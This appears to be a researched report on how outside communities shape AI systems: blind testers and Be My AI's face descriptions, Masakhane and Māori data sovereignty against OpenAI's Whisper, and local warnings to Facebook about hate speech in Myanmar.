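Blind people who tested a model through the app Be My Eyes got a clearer answer. In March 2023 the app, which already connected blind users with sighted volunteers, began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which used an early version of GPT-4 with vision to describe photographs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

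The testers reported that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence, such as telling one of them about an item that was not on the menu. OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that such errors became less frequent and less severe during the test, and that testers noticed better text recognition and more detailed descriptions. Since OpenAI was also preparing the model for general release, some of the improvement would probably have happened without the testers. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

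Faces were the most contested issue. Testers wanted to know what people looked like, including their relatives and themselves, but OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions. The Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* features Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive and early tester, and reports that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to become a facial recognition machine. OpenAI was also concerned about privacy law and bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* quotes Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, as saying the company wanted "a two-way conversation with the public".

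In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes sided with the testers and distinguished identifying people from describing them, which the dispute had tended to confuse. Identifying a person means saying who they are, and the legal problems with that would take longer to resolve. Describing a person means saying what anyone nearby could see, such as a smile. The company said its users needed descriptions to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs.

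Be My AI soon started describing faces again, when David Redmond was about to go live on a podcast about the dispute. He asked why, and the chief executive of Be My Eyes told him only that the feature was currently working. A week after the company's statement, OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards so the product could describe people without naming them, because such descriptions benefit blind and low-vision users. It continued to block identification, and its model refused more than 98% of such requests in internal tests.

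This counts as a change before release, since Be My AI was still in testing. The reason OpenAI gave matches what the testers had asked for, and the company quoted their comments when it explained its plans. Pressure may also have contributed, because the press had covered the problem and Be My Eyes was a valuable partner. The testers had three advantages that the South Asian participants lacked: they used the product every day, an organisation negotiated for them, and OpenAI could grant their main request without favouring some testers over others.

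Face descriptions have created a new difficulty for blind users, who cannot check them in a mirror. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that one user felt insecure because an AI model's description of his hair colour and expression did not match his own understanding.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) interviewed 14 users and found other faults in Be My AI, which still invented details, misread social situations and often failed to identify what the user wanted. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the specific information a user needs. In 2023, OpenAI had counted more detailed descriptions as progress. They may well have been for someone exploring a family photograph, but someone checking the expiry date on a carton of milk does not need a description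 of the carton.

### Why companies do not do more of this

Involving outsiders this closely seems to be uncommon. Mushkani found few projects that involved outsiders in training a model, and the companies that Kallina and colleagues surveyed relied mostly on user tests. Neither study focused on the laboratories that build the most powerful models. *Going Public* (2023), by Groves, Peppin and colleagues, looked more closely at commercial laboratories through interviews with 12 industry practitioners and experts. It found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. Interviews with so few people can reveal why this happens but not how common it is.

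One reason was cost. A Diverse Voices panel takes each of its two facilitators about 40 hours, so three panels take

3 × 2 × 40 = 240 hours,

or six weeks of full-time work for one person. Paying twelve panellists $150 each, as in the automated driving trial, would add $1,800. A small charity would struggle with this, and the Seattle team never found the money to translate its toolkit. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, the cost is negligible, so "too expensive" probably means that nobody with a budget considers the work a priority. Groves and colleagues also found that participation was scattered across teams, which makes it easy for one team's lesson never to reach another.

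Speed is a better excuse, because the toolkit took a year, from March 2019 to March 2020, and some AI companies now release several models in that time. A consultation tied to one model may finish after its replacement has come out. Be My Eyes avoided this by having testers use the product while OpenAI was still changing it. This example also weakens the argument from secrecy, since OpenAI gave the testers access months before it released the model's vision features to the public. Companies with good reasons to keep a product confidential can still share it with a limited group.

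Developers also doubt that a few people can speak for a whole community. Táíwò's criticism of unelected spokespeople and the disagreements among Google's participants both give them some reason for this doubt. But the doubt is a reason to consult several groups separately and report where they disagree. A developer who consults nobody relies on its own staff, who have even less claim to represent the community.

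### Participation as cover

Sloane, Moss and colleagues popularised the term "participation-washing" in AI with *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images, or solve the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, do work that helps train models, sometimes without knowing it. Consultation includes workshops where people give advice. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships and a real shift in power. A company can call all three "participation" and let the public assume it means the third. Birhane and colleagues also warned that industry could co-opt participation.

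The charge does not fit the Google study very well. The study reports embarrassing faults in the company's own models and describes itself as a limited form of engagement. The charge fits OpenAI's account of the blind testers better. The document that lists their complaints also calls the product "unprecedented", so the testers served as advertising too, although they did get their face descriptions. A company can both learn from people and exploit them for publicity, so the charge is hard to settle by looking at the company's motives.

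A record of what participants requested and what the company refused is a better guide to how much power they had. OpenAI or Google could let readers check this by publishing a table like the Seattle team's, with a row for each request and an added column for refusals. Groves and colleagues found no incentive for companies to be open about participation. Critics who condemn every modest workshop as a sham make openness even less attractive, because a company can avoid that criticism by consulting nobody.

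### Whom to ask about a general-purpose model

The Seattle campaigners knew which city they were dealing with and could find out which technologies it used. The developer of a general-purpose model has no definite community to consult, because people may use the model to mark essays in Lagos or summarise medical records in Lyon. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues conclude that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for universal use, and propose involving them in work closer to its applications.

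They divide the work into three layers. The general model is the foundation. Above it is a "subfloor", where people in one field, such as journalism or clinical care, develop shared data, technical tools and rules. At the "surface", the people affected by a particular application help decide how it uses the model. In farming, growers' associations from many regions could build a shared set of tests for sowing advice at the subfloor, including tests for valleys where the rains can start falsely. Growers in each valley could then help shape their own app without starting from nothing.

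Be My AI supports this argument. GPT-4 had no particular community of users, but Be My AI was for blind people, so OpenAI could make an arrangement about faces for that product without changing the rule for everyone. However, Be My Eyes agreed with its users and still had to wait for OpenAI, which controlled the model. Similarly, a Bangladeshi publisher can reject pictures with Hindi text, but it may not be able to make someone else's model write Bengali. People consulted about an application therefore need a way to get their findings to the model's developer, and a reason to expect an answer.

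### Payment and credit

The organisers of the first Diverse Voices trial did not pay the panellists, who spent an average of six hours each on it. In the second trial they paid each panellist $150, or about $25 an hour if the work again took six hours. Google's participants received the local equivalent of $300 for three hours of meetings and a survey. Such payments address part of Berenstain's objection to unpaid teaching, and they help people take part who cannot afford to lose an afternoon's wages. A fee can also make people reluctant to criticise whoever is paying, so it should not depend on what they say.

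Qadri and colleagues identified participants only by number and country, and thanked them as a group. This protects people who speak frankly about caste or religion, but it also means that the Dalit academic who explained what was wrong with the pictures gets no public credit. The organisers could have let each participant choose whether to be named.

The Seattle team gave more credit as the project went on. The 2019 paper has nine authors, all of whom worked at universities. The 2021 paper has sixteen, including three ACLU staff and two people from other groups outside academia, and its acknowledgements name many of the people who gave feedback. Co-authorship also gave the five non-academics a say in how the paper described their work, which the participants in Google's study, who were identified by number, did not have.

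## Communities that build and govern their own language data

The people in those workshops and panels offered opinions and experience, but a company could release its product without either. Developers find it harder to do without speakers of languages that rarely appear online, because these speakers have the words and recordings from which a model could learn the language and can tell whether it has learned. They can set terms for providing their data and judgment, or refuse.

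### Why developers need the speakers

Language models learn mostly from the public web, much of it through Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), only 0.057% of those pages are in an African language. The archive recognises 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

Even languages with millions of speakers can have little text to train on. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) compared the number of articles in different Wikipedias, another standard source of training text. English had about 6.1 million articles for 1.27 billion speakers, or 4,800 per million speakers. Igbo, a Nigerian language, had 1,487 articles for 27 million speakers, or 55 per million. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers in East Africa, had none. Many people lacked a keyboard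 with the right letters, and few had a reason to start writing online in their language when there was so little to read in it.

Scraping more of the web does not solve the problem, because much of the text it turns up is bad. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, found that the Māori text in one large web collection was of poor quality and often not Māori at all. A developer who cannot read the language will not notice this, and so needs speakers both to supply good text and to check what the model produces.

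However, a company needs only some of the speakers to agree, and if one group turns down its offer for recordings, another may accept. The speakers' bargaining power therefore depends on whether they act together and whether the company can find enough material without them.

### Masakhane

In 2018, African institutions accounted for five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major conferences on language processing. Masakhane, a network of volunteers, set out to change that. It began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. Its goals, listed in *Masakhane* (2020), included building a community of researchers as well as data and tools.

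Anyone could join Masakhane, with or without qualifications. People came as translators, programmers or simply speakers, and could change roles as they learned. They followed online tutorials to train translation models, and they voted on the agendas of their meetings. Within a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed the translation models they valued most, and it published 46 benchmarks, meaning test scores for others to beat. These covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English.

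Participants also found text that an outsider would have struggled to reach. A Namibian held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped extract its multilingual records, which were public but hard to find in internal systems. The paper lists dozens of contributors as authors, after a symbol that stands for the whole community, and so credits them more fully than Google credited its South Asian participants.

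The volunteers' most useful contribution may have been checking the machine's translations. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 translations in ten days, including some from a survey about COVID-19. Nekoto and colleagues then scored the machine's versions against the corrected ones using BLEU, the usual score for machine translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a correct one.

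| Language | BLEU on the standard test | BLEU on the COVID-19 survey, against speakers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The second score was much lower for Dendi, Fon and Igbo, although one would expect it to be higher because a correction starts from the machine's own wording. The standard test came from the same collection of missionary texts as most of the training data, so it gave little indication of how a model would perform on a health survey.

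Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar standard scores, but their scores from volunteer evaluators differed by 74 points. A developer who relied on the standard test would have considered the two models about equally good. Part of the gap in the volunteers' scores came from Igbo's many dialects, because the model mixed them and the evaluator had to settle on one. Each language had only one or two volunteers, so the exact scores should be treated with caution, but one person's taste is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

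Google Cloud paid for Masakhane's computing on the larger datasets, and staff of Google and Amazon were among the paper's authors. Masakhane published its data and models for anyone to use, so companies could also use them without paying or asking. This makes it hard to measure how much companies have benefited from the volunteers' work.

### What Meta asked speakers

In 2022 Meta released translation models for 202 languages, when widely available systems covered about 130. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that Meta's researchers interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 languages for the project, for about an hour and a half each. Most were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. The researchers conceded that the interviewees might not share the views of their communities back home, but argued that exposure to criticism of technology could make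 them more alert to its risks. That may be so, but an engineer in California probably can't say reliably what a farmer in Ethiopia needs from a translator.

A Bhojpuri speaker found that correcting a commercial system's translation took longer than translating by hand. A few speakers had seen crude or toxic output. A Moroccan Arabic speaker warned Meta not to favour one form of Arabic over the others, and an Igbo speaker hoped translation would help people write about Igbo culture on Wikipedia.

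Meta's work included much of this. The team started its list of languages with those that had their own Wikipedia, and provided translation support to Wikipedia's editors. It covered Kashmiri, Banjar and Central Kanuri in two scripts each, and compiled lists of toxic words in 200 languages. It also published its models and data, partly because speakers had stressed transparency.

This looks like a change made before release, though the evidence is weaker than the Seattle team's dated record of requests and responses. *No Language Left Behind* ties its emphasis on Wikipedia and openness to the interviews, but Meta could have had its own reasons for both. The paper also cites Nekoto and colleagues on translation projects' neglect of African languages. Meta evidently knew of Masakhane's complaint, but it did not adopt Masakhane's method of having speakers run the research themselves.

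Criticism of the data came from New Zealand. Meta had extended an existing test, FLoRes-101, for which professional translators put 3,001 Wikipedia sentences into 101 languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed the Māori version as they would a student's work. The translator had used a word for physical or emotional weight to translate "heavy" in "heavy traffic". Many macrons, the marks that show long vowels, were wrong, and many sentences followed English grammar. The text mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

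They found similar faults in FLEURS, a speech test in which people read 2,009 of the same sentences aloud. It had only four Māori speakers, and two of them pronounced the language poorly. These faults do not show that Meta's translations were bad in Māori or any other language. But developers tend to improve whatever raises a model's test score, and a model could lose points on this test for writing better Māori than the translator.

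### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Duncan and colleagues work for Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. British colonisation had left few Māori able to speak their language. According to Hickey (2022), 90% of Māori schoolchildren spoke it in 1913, but only 12% of Māori did in 1985. By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, so Te Hiku decided to build transcription software, with support from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund.

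The station asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that more than 2,500 people recorded over 200,000 phrases in ten days. Hickey puts the total at 310 hours, which is about seven minutes a person. People were probably more willing to record for their own tribes' station than they would have been for a foreign company.

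Te Hiku trained its first speech recognition model on nearly 400 hours of such recordings. It later added material from its archive, along with New Zealand English, because many speakers switch between the two languages. Over successive versions, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 27% to 10%. Lee, writing for NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose software Te Hiku uses, puts the accuracy at 92%.

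Te Hiku measured the improvement on its own benchmark, which includes four native speakers born before 1930. The community mainly wanted to restore the sound of that generation, who had grown up with little English at home. As the model got better at recognising their speech, it got slightly worse with younger first-language speakers and with bilingual speech, and Te Hiku accepted the loss. A company that tuned its product for the average user would probably have made the opposite choice. The model's results on FLEURS also steadily declined, so anyone who relied on that test would have concluded that Te Hiku was making the model worse.

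Several companies offered to commercialise the data, and Te Hiku turned them down. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that it was up to Māori to decide "whether Siri should speak Māori". Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes him as saying that the colonisers had beaten the language out of his people's grandparents and that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

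Public money made it easier for Te Hiku to refuse to sell its language data. According to RNZ, the New Zealand government agreed to fund Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020. A group without such support might have to sell, and Te Hiku could find it harder to refuse once the grant runs out.

Te Hiku Media set out its terms in a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the terms for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, recordings stay in the care of whoever uploaded them, and no one may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku also accepted limits on its own work in 2024, when it received archive recordings on condition that it not rebroadcast them or reuse them in ways the parties had not agreed to. The conditions also included a review of how well its tools handled dialects and names no longer in use.

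### Whisper and the missing answer

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free model that transcribes speech in many languages. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in Māori. The Māori audio was more than three times what Te Hiku had gathered from volunteers for its first model, and OpenAI had not needed to buy any of it from Te Hiku.

Te Hiku's objection appeared in Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where OpenAI had found Indigenous data, who had given the company access, and who had given it the right to make something from that data and release the result to everyone. Willison (2023) reproduces these questions in *8th February 2023*.

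The argument moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a discussion there titled *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how developers could use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language. Another user, who did not work for OpenAI, replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because no one else had the recordings, and suggested a setting that would stop Whisper from ever choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. The setting would have been a poor remedy, since the model would keep whatever it had learned from the recordings while Māori speakers lost the use of it. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that his group was not asking for access to the data: "we want to know what data was used, where it came from".

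OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment in April 2023, and it does not appear to have answered since. A later version of Whisper, large-v3, still transcribes Māori, and *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes its results as very good. Te Hiku's objection ranks at the lowest degree on the scale of influence, no reply.

Jigsaw, by contrast, had answered complaints about Perspective within days. Those critics wanted better scores, which Jigsaw could supply by adding training examples. Te Hiku was asking about permission, which better performance could not settle. Any right OpenAI granted to Māori speakers would also be hard to deny to speakers of the other languages in the dataset. The Waikato researchers consider a model's skill in Māori a loss of sovereignty if Māori have no control over it, so for them Whisper's improvement made the problem more serious.

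The law gave Te Hiku little help. New Zealand recognises the language as a *taonga*, or treasure, belonging to the Māori people (Kukutai, 2024). But Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Context that companies had no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or give them access to it.

### The CARE principles

What Te Hiku wanted from OpenAI resembles the principles that Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted at a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) explain the four principles that CARE stands for in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The examples in the last column apply them to a speech model.

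| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people can use the data and gain from it | Speakers get transcripts of their own archives |
| Authority to control | The people govern the data, including data that others hold | A tribe decides whether a company may train on its recordings |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data build respectful relationships and local skills | The developer helps to train engineers who speak the language |
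| Ethics | The people themselves assess harms, benefits and future uses | Families decide whether software may imitate an elder's voice |

Indigenous data, in this sense, covers more than language. It includes information about a people's land, individual members and history, whoever collected it.

Carroll and colleagues designed CARE to work alongside the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE concerns people and the purpose of the data, rather than the data itself. FLEURS shows why one might want both sets of principles, since anyone can find, download and reuse it under an open licence, but its Māori recordings serve Māori speakers badly.

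"Authority to control" is the most demanding of the four principles and the hardest to apply. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, and the principles give nobody the power to make them comply. It can also be unclear who should exercise this authority. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that its benchmark leans towards the Māori of the far north.

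Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, supports data sovereignty but calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language. Taiuru points to an online dictionary that charges its users and to people who coined Māori terms for Android phones but did not share them. In Taiuru's view, nobody objects to such things until an outsider threatens a Māori business. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says they guard a language for all its speakers, but it does not strengthen a foreign company's claim to the language.

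### Open data or closed data

There are good reasons to publish language data, as Masakhane and Meta did. A small community can rarely afford to build everything itself, and open data lets a student in Lagos improve a model without asking permission. Some speakers Meta interviewed said that inclusion in commercial services made them feel seen. One thought it could push local institutions to invest more in teaching neglected languages. If speakers withhold their data, companies may leave the language out, and young people will use English on their phones. Te Hiku itself benefited from openness, since it built its first model with Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech software.

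The case for keeping data closed is that openness helps the rich most. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips that could cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, according to the Waikato researchers. Even at the lower price, the chips alone would cost

16,000 × $25,000 = $400 million.

When a radio station publishes its recordings, they are available to everybody, but very few organisations can use them at scale. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* warns that by simply opening access, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

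Whisper's release weakens both arguments. Te Hiku refused to sell, and a major product still included Māori, so refusal does not always leave a language out. But the licence could not prevent this, because it binds only people who use Te Hiku's tools, and OpenAI took Whisper's training audio from the web. Refusal should work better for a language such as Damara, which had no Wikipedia articles in 2020, though a company is also less likely to make an offer for a language with so few speakers.

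Closed data also hinders science. Te Hiku keeps its benchmark private to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders cannot readily check the 10% error rate or use the benchmark to find faults in Whisper. Te Hiku does collaborate with others working on Māori speech who get in touch. Access on request seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody has time to answer the requests.

Others have proposed more options. Taiuru proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's, which refer to New Zealand's founding treaty and the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. Running Wolf suggested a data cooperative that would pay communities. A cooperative could keep groups from undercutting one another, since a company would have to negotiate with all its members at once. But it would still depend on companies coming to it instead of scraping the web.

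### Refusal as teaching

Te Hiku intends to teach the industry through its refusals as well as protect the language. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, it calls its approach to AI "one the industry needs" and invites people to visit.

By refusing to work with a company, a community can challenge an assumption that consultation tends to leave unexamined. A company that surveys Māori speakers about how its assistant should pronounce their language has already assumed that the assistant should speak it. Te Hiku reopens that question by turning the company away. A group that holds the data may be unable to stop a project, but it can at least refuse to take part.

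A refusal counts as reverse tutelage only if developers learn something from it, and OpenAI shows no sign of having done so. Te Hiku's ideas have spread further among communities in a similar position. Te Hiku has published a guide to writing a stewardship licence, Taiuru built on Te Hiku's licence terms, and Jones said in 2023 that Te Hiku was discussing its technology with other Indigenous groups.

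### Funding, control and performance in 2026

Much of the recent money for African language technology comes from governments and international bodies. In July 2026 the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, joined the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo in a programme to extend Nigeria's approach to language models across the continent (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). A month earlier the World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, started work in Malawi to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Another programme, LINGUA Africa, chose 26 projects in more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, for uses such as health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*).

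African organisations are also building their own models. Vambo AI, a South African start-up, trained a model called MORENA from scratch in 12 African languages, English and French. It released the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). MORENA has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Tether, an outside company, has released open models that translate 19 African languages on a phone without an internet connection, according to Whitehead's *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (2026).

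Local funding or a local developer does not guarantee that speakers have control. A ministry that pays for recordings may license them to anyone it chooses, and anyone, including a foreign company, can build on a model with open weights. Masakhane's volunteers chose their own languages and research questions, but a translator hired by a government for a national model may have no more say than one hired by Meta.

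The dispute continues in New Zealand, where Māori experts warned in June 2026 that AI could become a new form of digital colonisation without stronger protections (Husband 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0*). Weeks later, Tukaki (2026), in *Māori-Led AI*, reported a new partnership that aims to base AI on *tikanga*, or Māori custom.

The quality of AI in these languages still varies a good deal. In the Waikato tests, Whisper transcribed Māori very well, while smaller open models such as Llama 3 and Phi-3 often answered questions in Māori with nonsense or "I dont know". Those models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) described continuing trouble with local speech in June. Speakers will also need to check high scores for newer models, because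 a model can do well on sentences translated from English Wikipedia and still fail to understand an older person speaking the language.

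## Warnings from users and workers abroad

Burmese was another language that a large company's software read badly. Facebook uses AI to rank the posts each person sees and to look for posts that break its rules. In August 2017 a user in Myanmar used a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in a post urging people to kill all those they saw. Facebook automatically translated the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but an official admitted that this system also struggled with Burmese script. By then, people who could read such posts had been warning Facebook for nearly four years.

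### Myanmar before the violence of 2017

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the phone market the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site. Facebook had no staff in the country.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) traces the warnings back to November 2013, when Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker, met Elliott Schrage, a Facebook vice president, at the company's headquarters. Callan had been studying the hate speech that followed the June 2012 riots between Buddhists and Rohingya, which killed at least 80 people. Schrage referred her to a project to spread internet access and to two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. Callan said none of them could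 deal with the actual problem.

In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent Facebook specific examples, and the company removed a page whose title promised genocide. In a private Facebook group that included company staff, activists complained about a photograph of an aid worker with a caption calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook had rejected the original report. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the user had reported the photograph but not the caption above it. Facebook eventually took the post down, but the activists had been trying to show that the reporting system itself was confusing.

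Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015 to more than a dozen employees. Two months later David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Yangon, told another audience there that people were using the platform to stir up hatred. "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly," he said later. That year Facebook had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

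These warnings mostly got replies but did not lead to change. Facebook fixed individual posts and hired a few reviewers, but the people who listened seem to have lacked the authority or the will to do more.

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police stations, Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. The United Nations accused the army of killings, mass rape, arson and ethnic cleansing, which the government denied. Nobody can say how much of this violence better moderation on Facebook would have prevented, since the army did not depend on the platform to carry out its attacks.

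### The letter of April 2018

That September, Buddhists received chain messages on Facebook Messenger warning that Muslims were about to attack them, and Muslims received the same warning about Buddhists. In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the news site Vox that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them.

Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) disputed Facebook's account in an open letter, writing, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They had emailed Facebook on 9 September, after the messages had circulated for three days. The matter reached Zuckerberg more than four days after the messages began circulating. By then they had spread across the country and set off at least three violent incidents. Messenger, at least in Myanmar, had no button for reporting a conversation. The groups got through because one of them spoke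 confident English and knew senior staff.

In the letter, they also complained that Facebook let them talk only to its policy team. They wanted to meet its engineers, who could trace the original senders and remove every copy of a post once somebody had identified it. Facebook had not responded to their offers to help or to many of the points they made at a briefing in December.

Zuckerberg replied the next day. He apologised for misspeaking and said that Facebook had added "dozens" of Burmese-language reviewers and a product team working on tools for Myanmar (Roose and Mozur, 2018, *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology*). The activists were underwhelmed, according to BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg’s attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018). They pointed out that Facebook had about 1,700 staff in Germany, where a strict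 law required it to remove hate speech within 24 hours.

Groups in Sri Lanka published a similar letter that month. Global Voices' *Netizen Report* (2018) says they cited a post, shared during religious riots, that called for killing all Muslims.

### What changed, and who caused it

Several parties were putting pressure on Facebook in 2018. A UN investigator had said in March that the platform had "turned into a beast", and Zuckerberg was about to testify to the US Senate. The details of each change give some idea of who caused it.

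| Change at Facebook | Date | Likeliest cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens of Burmese reviewers and a product team | Before 6 April 2018 | Earlier warnings, the UN or the press | Zuckerberg's reply to the letter already mentioned them |
| A tool for reporting Messenger conversations | By August 2018 | The letter | The letter had named this gap |
| A human rights assessment | May to September 2018 | Local organisations | Facebook said they had asked for it |
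| Removal of posts found by Reuters | August 2018 | The press | Facebook acted after Reuters sent it examples |
| A ban on the army chief | August 2018 | The UN | Facebook acted when UN investigators published their preliminary findings |

The change in the first row is the most important and the hardest to attribute. The letter can't have caused hiring that came before it, but more than four years of warnings may have. Local people had explained in detail what was broken, and the press and the UN probably made the problem urgent, much as protest got the AIDS activists a hearing.

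Facebook's ban on the army chief is easier to attribute. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) calls it belated and ties it to the release of the UN report. Local groups had taught Facebook about buttons, fonts and response times, but it took an international body to get the company to act against the country's most powerful man.

Facebook also changed a rule so that it would remove false news that could contribute to imminent violence. Su (2018) announced the change in *Update on Myanmar*, a post for the company, and admitted that Facebook had been "too slow". A network of independent organisations would help to identify such false news, which gave local judgement a formal part in moderation in Myanmar, Sri Lanka, India and other countries.

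BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, based its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* of Facebook in Myanmar (2018) on two visits and conversations with about 60 people, whose names it kept secret for their safety. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept control of the text. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018, and recommended a human rights policy, a stricter reading of the rule on violence and more use of local knowledge. Meta, as Facebook has called itself since 2021, says in its *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* that these recommendations informed significant investments. But some of the recommendations described work Facebook had already begun. For instance, it had made the stricter rule on false news public before BSR finished.

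In November 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) reported that Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. That was about one for every 180,000 of the 18 million users Reuters had counted. Facebook was also helping phones switch to the international standard for Burmese text from Zawgyi, a local encoding that its software had trouble processing. Its AI would now show certain violent posts to fewer people while reviewers checked them, so the changes affected how posts were ranked as well as which were removed.

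In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook had found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2018 the figure was 63%. It acted on about 64,000 items in that quarter, so it found

64,000 × 0.63 ≈ 40,000

by itself, and other people reported the remaining 24,000 or so. The letter had complained that Facebook relied too much on outsiders, and these figures show that it came to rely on them less. They can't show how much hate speech nobody caught. In the same quarter, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still online, some of them six years old.

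On this report's scale, all of this counts as repair after release, and it came about a year too late for the Rohingya who had fled.

### The Trusted Partner programme

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a private channel for reporting dangerous posts, hacked accounts and mistaken removals. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) suggests that partners often still needed a personal contact at Meta to get help, which the channel should have made unnecessary.

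Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a partner, proposed a joint review in 2021. Meta agreed but withdrew in 2022, and Internews went ahead with interviews, surveys and informal discussions. It reached 24 of the 465 partners (about 5%), and these came from every major region.

Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for some of Meta's responses, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews once waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting violence against LGBT people. After the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine usually got an answer within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the war in Tigray. The reports were similar, so Internews argues that Meta's priorities explain the difference.

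One partner reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State group, one of them with a doctored picture. Meta replied that the posts broke no rule. It removed them only after the man was killed and the partner sent it the news. Under its rule on harmful misinformation, Meta depends on partners to judge when a falsehood is likely to get someone hurt. It still reserves the right to disagree, and the partners did not know who made that decision or how. Fricker's testimonial injustice may have played a part, but the reviewer may also have had too little time for each case.

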